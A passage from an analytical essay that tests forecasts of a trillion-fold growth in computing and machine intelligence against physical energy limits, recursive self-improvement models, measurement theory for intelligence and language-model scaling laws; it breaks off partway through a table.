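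Electricity has been a small part of the price of computing so far, which may be why forecasters who relied on price could ignore it. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at about $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips keep getting cheaper and electricity doesn't, electricity will eventually make up most of the price of a calculation.

### An earlier starting year

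A trillion-fold rise is much easier to reach if it is counted from an earlier year, because some of the growth has already happened. Kurzweil's forecast in Psychology Today, for example, dates from 2000. Hilbert and López's total for 2007 and their growth rate of 95% a year imply that the world's computers could carry out about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2000. The table shows how much growth is still needed for a trillion-fold rise from four different starting years. It treats an instruction as equal to an 8-bit operation, which is only a rough match, and its 2026 figure covers just AI chips.

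| Starting year | Operations per second in that year | Rise still needed from January 2026 | Power at January 2026 efficiency | Power with chips 400 times better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | 24,000-fold | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 6 × 10¹¹ W |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 60 million-fold | 6 × 10¹⁷ W | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ W |
| 2007 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 6.5 billion-fold | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ W | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ W |
| 2026 | 3 × 10²² | Trillion-fold | 10²² W | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ W |

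If chips reached the central limit, a trillion-fold rise from 1986 would take about a sixth of the electricity the world now generates. The same rise from 2000 would take just under 1% of the Earth's sunlight, which would be an enormous engineering project but wouldn't break any law of physics. The same rise from 2026 would take about 150 times all of that sunlight. The claim that computing will grow a trillion-fold "this century" is therefore far more cautious than the claim that it will grow a trillion-fold from now on.

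### Reversible chips and computers in space

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in steps that lose no information. One way is to replace the AND gate with a *Toffoli gate*, which has three inputs and three outputs. It passes the first two bits through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and because the gate keeps those two, the computer can run the step backwards.

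In principle, such a reversible computer can take energy from a battery, use it to perform a step, and then put it back. Lloyd noted around 2000 that engineers had already built reversible electronic circuits, which gave off considerably less heat. Ho and colleagues left reversible chips out of their estimate because these chips would require a substantial redesign.

Reversible computing saves energy, but it is slow, because a circuit has to be charged gently for the energy to be recovered. Running it at a tenth of the speed cuts the energy lost per step to roughly a tenth, but a reversible machine would then need ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. It also has to store its intermediate results until it can run the calculation backwards to clear them, which takes extra memory and about twice as many steps. It still has to erase some bits, because correcting errors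 means discarding wrong values. If engineers could make reversible chips cheaply in very large numbers, however, efficiency could exceed the limit for conventional chips, and no other route on Earth leads to a trillion-fold rise from 2026.

Computing in space would raise the supply of energy instead. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so even 10²² watts is only one part in 38,000 of its output. With conventional chips at the central limit, perfect solar panels near the Earth's orbit would have to cover about 150 times the area of the Earth's disc. Each square metre of panel would need roughly a square metre of radiator, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Running the chips at 150 K instead of 300 K would halve the Landauer limit, but each square metre of radiator would then give off only a sixteenth of the heat. None of this is physically impossible,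 but a forecast of a trillion-fold rise from 2026 with ordinary chips is also a forecast of construction in space on a planetary scale.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd asked what the laws of physics would allow if engineering were no obstacle. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a clearly different one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer with energy E can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations per second, whether it divides the energy among many slow gates or a few fast ones. Lloyd's example is a one-kilogram laptop. If all of its mass became usable energy (E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

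The laptop's contents would be at nearly 600 million K, and Lloyd compares them to a thermonuclear explosion. Just to get rid of its errors, the laptop would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, even assuming fewer than one error in ten billion operations.

He also gives a figure for ordinary matter, which doesn't have to explode. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. A trillion-fold rise from 2026 comes to 3 × 10³⁴ per second. Even if each multiplication took a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations, a few grams of matter would be enough. Heat limits the forecast, rather than matter or speed, because if each of those 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 170 times as much power as the Earth receives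 from the Sun.

Lloyd's limit does constrain Kurzweil's price curve. By Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 would buy 10⁵⁸ calculations per second in 2100. Under that limit, a computer that fast would have to convert more than 18,000 tonnes of matter completely into energy.

### When feedback speeds growth up

These ceilings apply to operations, but better algorithms can get more out of each one. AI systems could also improve algorithms by themselves more easily than other parts of AI, since writing software doesn't require building a factory. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Whether this follows depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

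Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to reach a given level of performance. If A rises by 1%, the rate at which researchers and AI systems improve A will change by some percentage, which we can call ε. When ε is constant, A grows according to

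dA/dt = kA^ε

Everything else, including the number of human researchers and the supply of chips, stays fixed. The table shows what happens if A initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year.

| ε | Growth rate | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Keeps falling | 42 times higher |
| 1 | Stays the same | 59,000 times higher |
| 1.5 | Keeps rising | Infinite after 1.8 years |

An infinite result is a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Cunningham and colleagues call any case with ε above 1 *self-sustaining acceleration*, and they expect ε to change over time, so an acceleration could start and then fade. In Kurzweil's first pair of growth equations, ε is exactly 1, and a slight change in either direction would produce a different type of growth. In one model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, ε is 2 because a machine's ability to improve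 itself rises with its intelligence while further improvements also get easier. The machine's intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks such growth assumptions are far too strong. He argues that it would be extraordinary for machines to keep getting smarter at an exponential or faster rate until they exceed us as we exceed mice, so those who predict it must do more than show that it is possible or offer a few suggestive considerations. To show how such curves can mislead, he notes that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that rose to infinity in 2026. The population did grow very fast for some time, but demographers now expect it to level off.

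Thorstad next objects that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more on research. He argues that machines wouldn't escape this problem, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

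*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) answers arguments of this sort by pointing out that progress can accelerate even while each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work done grows faster still. Writing and printing had this effect because they let people build on each other's results instead of repeating them. In the equation, ε is the sum of two effects. Suppose a 1% rise in A makes further discoveries only 0.3% faster by itself, so that progress would fade with a fixed number of researchers. If the same 1% also improves AI researchers enough to add another 0.8%, ε is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

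This reply shows that Thorstad's objection isn't decisive, but it doesn't show that the actual numbers are as the reply supposes. If chip research, Thorstad's own example, keeps getting less productive at the rate it did from 1971 to 2014, the industry will need about 145 times its 2026 research effort by 2100 just to keep growth constant. Finding that many human engineers would be hard, but such an increase is much easier to imagine if AI systems could do the work.

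Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If researchers could eliminate nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time but couldn't reduce the rest, the algorithm would get only ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power stations also take time to build, and one slow step can delay everything that depends on it. Bottlenecks seem to me a better argument against an explosion within months than against a rise over 74 years, which leaves time to build many factories. His objection about physical limits is stronger against the longer rise, because those limits hardly matter for the first thousandfold gain but become severe over a trillionfold one.

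Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in Elo ratings. But an Elo rating is based on the logarithm of the odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The dispute is over whether the rating or the odds measure intelligence.

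Thorstad finds the leading arguments for an explosion weak. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers always produce proportionally more intelligent machines, and cited the gap between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before the easy discoveries were gone. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with a talent for designing machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed nothing of the kind. To support his assumption that improvements get easier, Bostrom supposed that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. The effort was not constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows, so Thorstad seems clearly right on this point.

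Thorstad argues against claims about the growth of intelligence, mainly claims that it will accelerate. His objections therefore don't count much against steady growth in computing power, which has already risen a trillion-fold by Nordhaus's measure. He himself notes that a quantity growing 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. But Kurzweil's figures for the 2040s depend on acceleration, and his explanation for it has the weakness that Thorstad identifies.

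### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues used published data to check whether AI progress has reached self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration requires the product to exceed 1:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × better AI gained from algorithms > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They estimate that both have tripled every year, so the return is 1. They measure how good an AI system is with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many tests. A model gains about 6.5 points when training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms help in the same way. Nobody knows how much each extra ECI point raises research effort, so they calculated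 the minimum needed for acceleration, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that level, a one-point improvement leads to just enough extra research to produce the next point.

Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual gain per point. The AI company Anthropic released the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 ÷ 16), well below the 15% threshold, which would require a gain of about twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues note that the fourfold figure is also probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough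 for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study of basic training methods. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year, which covers all of the methods that go into a model. If the 2026 estimate is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than that, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

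METR, a research group that tests AI systems, published a note by two of the paper's authors that calls the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft", and says that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out (METR, 2026). The calculation is best read as a way to track the feedback as better data arrive.

Cunningham and colleagues give several reasons why an acceleration might not last. AI systems may first make the improvements that are easy to find and check. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that helps to pick apples but so far reaches only the low ones. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting the cost of that one to zero only halves the total. AI might also get much better at research on algorithms, where a computer can quickly test whether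 a change worked, without getting much better at anything else. That ability could rise very fast without showing up in the economy.

More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop could accelerate growth without AI doing any research, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower than a loop driven by AI research, and it is constrained by the limits on energy. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so politics may limit growth long before the supply of sunlight does.

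Better algorithms may not offer a way around those limits either. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited models trained with large amounts of computing power. In an extreme version of this, described by Cunningham and colleagues, an algorithm helps only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit it. If A is the level of the algorithms and T is training compute, capability is then min(A, T) × T. With T fixed, capability rises with A until A equals T, and then stops rising. Researchers may have found mainly algorithms of this kind because they had ever more computing power to use them on, in which case they might find other kinds once it ran short. If they didn't, even a very successful AI researcher could not raise capability further until new power stations made more computing power available.

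## What it would take to say one mind is a trillion times more intelligent

It makes sense to multiply computing power, because a chip that performs no operations does no computing, and two identical chips perform twice as many operations per second as one. Kurzweil applies the same arithmetic to intelligence in his forecasts. This needs its own justification, because multiplying makes no sense for many numbers, even when they describe real differences.

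### When multiplying makes sense

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual answer in the journal *Science* in 1946. A committee of British scientists had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure a sensation, such as how loud a sound seems. Stevens replied that "measurement" covers several kinds of scale, which differ in how far you can change the numbers without losing information. Apart from numbers that are only labels, such as those on football shirts, he described these:

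- An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, diamond scores 10 and corundum 9 because diamond scratches corundum. Any other numbers in the same order would do as well.
- An *interval scale* also makes differences comparable. The gap between 10 °C and 20 °C is as large as the gap between 20 °C and 30 °C. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.36.
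- A *ratio scale* has a true zero, as mass does. Two kilograms is twice as much as one kilogram, and it is still twice as much in pounds.

"A trillion times more" therefore means something only on a ratio scale. Suppose that system A scores 10 on a test of intelligence and system B scores 20, and that the test establishes only their order. We can then replace each score x with any formula that keeps B ahead:

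| New score | A | B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| x + 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1.01 |
| 10^(0.3x) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^(1.2x) | 10¹² | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |

All four rows describe the same two systems equally well. If the test were an interval scale, only the first two rows would be acceptable, but even those give different ratios.

Mass has a ratio scale because we can add masses together. Two one-kilogram bags in one pan of a balance match a two-kilogram bag in the other, so anyone can check what "twice as heavy" means. To build such a scale for intelligence, we would need an agreed way of adding minds together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, but some other way of combining the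 50,000 might have beaten him, which is part of why it is hard to agree on how to add minds.

A better theory can turn an interval scale into a ratio scale. Temperature scales had arbitrary zeros until nineteenth-century physicists worked out where absolute zero lies, and someone may yet find a true zero for intelligence.

### Why an IQ of 200 is not twice an IQ of 100

Psychologists make an IQ scale by giving a test to a large sample of people and ranking the results. They then assign numbers to the ranks so that the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than half the sample gets 100, someone who does better than 84% gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

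An IQ of 200 would be 6.67 standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion scores that high, and only eight billion people are alive. An IQ of 200 therefore describes how rare someone is, and doesn't mean they have twice as much of anything as the average person. If "a trillion times more intelligent" meant "as rare as one person in a trillion", it would correspond to an IQ of about 206.

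The ratio between two IQs also depends on the test publisher's choice of standard deviation. On the usual scale, the standard deviation is 15, so someone two standard deviations above the average scores 130 and someone two below scores 70, a ratio of 1.9. The Cattell scale has a standard deviation of 24, so the same two people score 148 and 52, a ratio of 2.8. Some psychologists treat IQ as an interval scale, on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve, but this doesn't give the scale the true zero that ratios require.

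IQ began as a ratio. Early testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. This ratio of ages is meaningful for children but not for adults, because the average 60-year-old doesn't outscore the average 30-year-old.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Ranking people against each other is no use for a machine that outperforms all of them. The best-known attempt at a measure for any possible mind comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an *agent* is anything that acts, and turn this into a formula:

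Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any world or game that a computer program could describe. The agent sends actions to the environment, which returns observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect, which is never more than 1. The sum runs over every such environment.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a reward if it guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time. If they are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess.

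K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people, for example, continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

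The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, scores lower than a trivial program that records which actions have brought rewards after each observation. That program can pick up some pattern in many environments, while Deep Blue does well in only one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward, scores highest. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation.

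The measure does not give sensible ratios between scores. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1. They think it natural to set up the measure so that an agent acting at random scores ½. Under that setup, no agent can score twice as much as one that acts at random.

Dropping that convention doesn't help much. One possible environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does. If a program of 39 bits or fewer can describe that environment (five letters of ordinary text take 40 bits), every agent scores at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹² from it alone. Since no agent's total score reaches 1, the best agent would score less than a trillion times as much as the worst.

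The weighting also hides the kind of advantage a superintelligent machine would presumably have. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, but performance in the simpler ones determines almost the whole score. A machine could be far better than people at running a laboratory or a government and still score barely higher.

### The choice of programming language

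The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the program. Changing the machine changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two. This difference is small relative to a long description, but Legg and Hutter's formula uses K as an exponent, so a 40-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion.

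Leike and Hutter, who is one of the two people who proposed the measure, showed how much scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. They describe a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. On that machine every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. With similar constructions they bring AIXI close to the lowest possible score and an agent that does nothing close to the highest. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

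A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has defined a natural one. One attempt looked for machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but its mathematics had no solution. If everyone used fairly simple machines, very different agents would probably rank in the same order, but the ratios between their scores would still vary with the machine.

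Nobody can calculate an exact score either, since no program can find the shortest description of every environment. This seems to me the least serious problem. Legg and Hutter compare it to randomness, which has a precise definition even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. They suggested estimating a score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

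### One test for animals, people and machines

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on tests that any kind of subject could take. His *anYnt* project builds on the same mathematics as Legg and Hutter (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012, *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*). The examiner can stop the test at any time and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. In a 2011 experiment, the project's researchers gave a version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a simple program that learns by trial and error. The two got similar scores. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a meal, so the test left out much of what people mean by intelligence.

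Hernández-Orallo later proposed plotting a subject's success against task difficulty. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, explain why the shape of this curve matters. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none above it, while another solves a random half of the tasks up to difficulty 20. If the tasks are spread evenly over the range, both systems have the same average score, but only the first is predictable. Hernández-Orallo calls a system more *general* the more tightly its successes cluster at the easy end.

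Difficulty might provide the unit that other measures lack. A problem's difficulty could be the number of bits a solver would have to guess correctly to find the answer by blind search. Suppose one machine can solve problems of up to 40 bits and another can solve problems of up to 80. The second machine's limit is twice as high in bits, but 2⁴⁰ times as high, or about a trillion, in the number of possible answers. Both ratios are correct, and no further testing of the machines would show which one is the ratio of their intelligence.

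Dhar and colleagues doubt that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. They think it may be a loose family of abilities, and they report that the AI models with the best scores on the ARC puzzles, a well-known intelligence test for machines, aren't always the ones people prefer in blind comparisons. This is weak evidence, since people may prefer an answer for its tone. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that human mental abilities have something in common. But Spearman's common factor, like IQ, has no zero point, so it can't be used to say that one mind is a trillion times more intelligent than another.

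Comparisons across all of life are even less precise. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, place bacteria, slime moulds, organs and living robots on a map whose axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. They warn that "the space is not metric", meaning that distances on the map have no numerical value. A slime mould can find an efficient route through a maze, but its position on the map doesn't imply that it is any number of times cleverer than a bacterium.

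### Efficiency instead of performance

Legg and Hutter quote Kurzweil's own definition: "Intelligence is the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals." This definition fits badly with his forecasts. If intelligence is the skilful use of limited resources, a machine doesn't become more intelligent just by having more of them, so a trillion-fold rise in computing power isn't a trillion-fold rise in intelligence.

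Legg and Hutter reject this kind of definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency, getting as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computing, as a separate and important goal.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula multiplies the skill a system reaches on a task by how far the task differs from what the system has met before, then divides by the knowledge and experience the system needed. The results are averaged over a chosen range of tasks. By this definition, a machine that masters chess by playing millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays fairly well after fifty.

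Amounts of experience have natural ratios, so a learner who needs ten games needs a hundredth as much experience as one who needs a thousand. But people already learn many things from so few examples that there isn't room for a trillion-fold improvement. If someone learns a card game in 20 rounds, a learner a trillion times better would have to learn it in one fifty-billionth of a round.

Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines a different kind of efficiency, *intelligence density*, as log N ÷ C, where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce and C is the number of bits needed to describe the system. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. A rock scores about zero, and there is no upper limit, so the measure looks like a ratio scale.

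Choi uses density to distinguish memorising from knowing. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits to store, so its density is about 0.01. Larger tables have lower densities. The multiplication method taught in schools takes about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. For numbers with n digits, its density is about 6.6n ÷ 800, which increases without limit as n grows. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if its density increases in this way.

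This distinction is useful, but it produces strange ratios. For ten-digit numbers, the multiplication method has a density of 0.08, while a single logic gate on a chip has 0.25, which makes the gate three times as intelligent. The same method becomes a trillion times as dense when the numbers get a trillion times longer. Choi himself relies on whether the density keeps growing, and treats its value at any one size as less important. By that criterion, the human brain and a large language model both know many subjects, but it doesn't rank them, let alone give a ratio.

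Comparing a brain and a language model at a fixed size requires choosing a level of detail. Choi puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ bits, counting synapses, and a language model at about 10¹² stored numbers. If both could produce equally many independent outputs, the model would be about six times as dense as the brain at 16 bits per number, and about three times as dense at 32 bits. Describing the brain molecule by molecule would change the answer far more. The measure also doesn't account for whether the outputs are correct, which Choi leaves as a separate question for each subject.

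### Ranking machines among people

A team at Google DeepMind that includes Legg has since proposed something closer to an IQ test. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The team would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, and report the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

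A profile showing the percentage of adults a machine beats at each ability would compare machines with people better than a single score can. A system might beat 99% of adults at reasoning but only 20% at learning, and the profile would show where it was likely to fail. But these percentages only rank a machine against people, and they stop at 100. A machine slightly better than everyone in the sample would get the same result as one that was better by any factor Kurzweil has proposed.

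Burnell and colleagues mention item response theory, a way of combining task results that could go further. In the version the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the odds that someone solves a problem equal the person's ability divided by the problem's difficulty. Someone with twice the ability has twice the odds of success on every problem. This is probably the best existing candidate for a ratio scale of mental ability, and it gives "a trillion times" a definite meaning. On a problem that a person has an even chance of solving, a machine a trillion times as able would fail about once in a trillion attempts.

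In chess, every 400-point lead in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds by ten, so a factor of a trillion would take a lead of 4,800 points. The best chess programs are only about 3,000 points above beginners.

The scale works only if a single factor fits every problem. One factor might fit reasonably well within chess, but it can't describe a machine that can prove new theorems and fails at puzzles most people find easy. Most psychologists use the logarithm of Rasch's ability figure, which predicts exactly the same results but turns "a trillion times" into "27.6 points higher". The choice between odds and their logarithm is a convention, as it is with Elo ratings.

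### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides minds beyond the human level into three forms, which differ in how well they can be compared using multiples. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Time is a ratio scale, so "a million times faster" has a clear meaning, and anyone could check it by timing the machine and a person on the same work. Burnell and colleagues, however, exclude speed from their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

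A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. The number of minds is also measured on a ratio scale, but their combined performance need not be. A trillion minds could check a trillion separate calculations in the time one mind takes to check one, but most of them would be idle during a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

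A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates the idea with the gap between people and other animals, which lack complex language and long-term planning. We could try to measure quality by counting how many ordinary people it would take to match the machine. This works for tasks that people can divide among themselves. But if the machine could solve a problem that no number of people could, the ratio would be infinite, even if the machine were only slightly better.

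Kurzweil's trillions therefore have a clear meaning for speed and for numbers of minds, as long as he specifies the human mind he is comparing them with, but not yet for quality. Bostrom argues that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so a large enough gain in speed or numbers might lead to a gain in quality. But nobody knows how much quality would improve for a given gain in speed or numbers.

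### Ratios as shorthand

It may be unfair to hold Kurzweil to the theory of measurement. People say "twice as clever" without having a scale in mind, and engineers who rate a car at 150 horsepower are comparing only its power with that of horses. "A trillion times more intelligent" may be shorthand for a trillion times the resources for thinking, or a trillion times the effect on the world. Both meanings are reasonable, and both quantities can be measured on ratio scales.

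Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean computing resources has to use it that way in other cases too. By Nordhaus's measure, computers in 2006 were already about two trillion times more powerful than a clerk with pencil and paper, but hardly anyone would call them two trillion times more intelligent. Someone using the word this way also can't draw conclusions about what machines will discover or control without evidence that performance rises with resources, and by how much. Calling resources "intelligence" makes it easy to miss this step, as when Kurzweil's forecast about computational power became one about intelligence on the cover of his 2024 book.

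The other reading measures intelligence by its effects, which is closer to why the forecasts matter. There are perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees, each using roughly 100 watts of food energy, or 2 × 10⁷ watts in total. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, a million times as much, though their brains are only about three times as large. A modest difference between minds can evidently go with an enormous difference in effects, so a trillion-fold rise in effects might not need anywhere near a trillion times the hardware.

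But energy use grew enormously without a comparable change in the brain. Fifty thousand years ago people had brains much like ours, and there were perhaps a million of them, using little more energy than their food and fires supplied. Most of the growth since then came from larger populations and from knowledge that people passed on. Someone who measures machine intelligence by its effects would have to separate the contribution of intelligence from causes like these, and choose an effect that can grow a trillion-fold. A machine can't win more than 100% of its chess games or cure more people than are ill, and the supply of sunlight rules out a trillion-fold rise in energy use on Earth.

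## Experiments that vary computing power and measure performance

Researchers have no agreed unit of intelligence, but they can run the same method with different amounts of computing power and record how the results change. They have done this most thoroughly with language models and board games. In both, performance reliably improves as computing power increases over several orders of magnitude, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

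### Loss and training compute

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of 0.

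Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on 96 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The largest model had 1.5 billion *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and the smallest had 768. They also varied the amount of text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the shape of the networks. Shape hardly mattered. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the training compute. When they divided the compute as well as possible between a larger model and more training, the loss was

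L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. This held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%, because 2^−0.05 is 0.966. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. For ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of text in three ways. They found with all three that parameters and text should grow about equally.

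They tested this against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice seems to have come from details of their set-up. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) got almost the same rule by copying their training schedule and way of counting parameters.

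Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little training text. They interpret the 1.69, which is a floor, as the part of the text that even a perfect model couldn't predict.

### What a trillion times more compute would buy

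Under Kaplan's law, a trillion times more compute divides the loss by (10¹²)^0.05 = 10^0.6, or about four.

Hoffmann's formula takes a little more work. Training uses about six operations per parameter for each token, so C = 6ND. If a developer divides the compute between N and D in the best way, the two shrinking terms together (the *reducible* loss) fall in proportion to C raised to the power

−(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) = −0.154

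A trillion times more compute therefore divides the reducible loss by 10^(12 × 0.154), or about 70, but does not change the irreducible loss. With Gopher's compute, the formula gives a best total loss of 1.93, of which 0.24 is reducible. With a trillion times as much compute, the reducible part is 0.003 and the total is 1.69.

| Measure | Effect of a trillion times more compute |
|---|---|
| Total loss, Kaplan's law | Four times lower |
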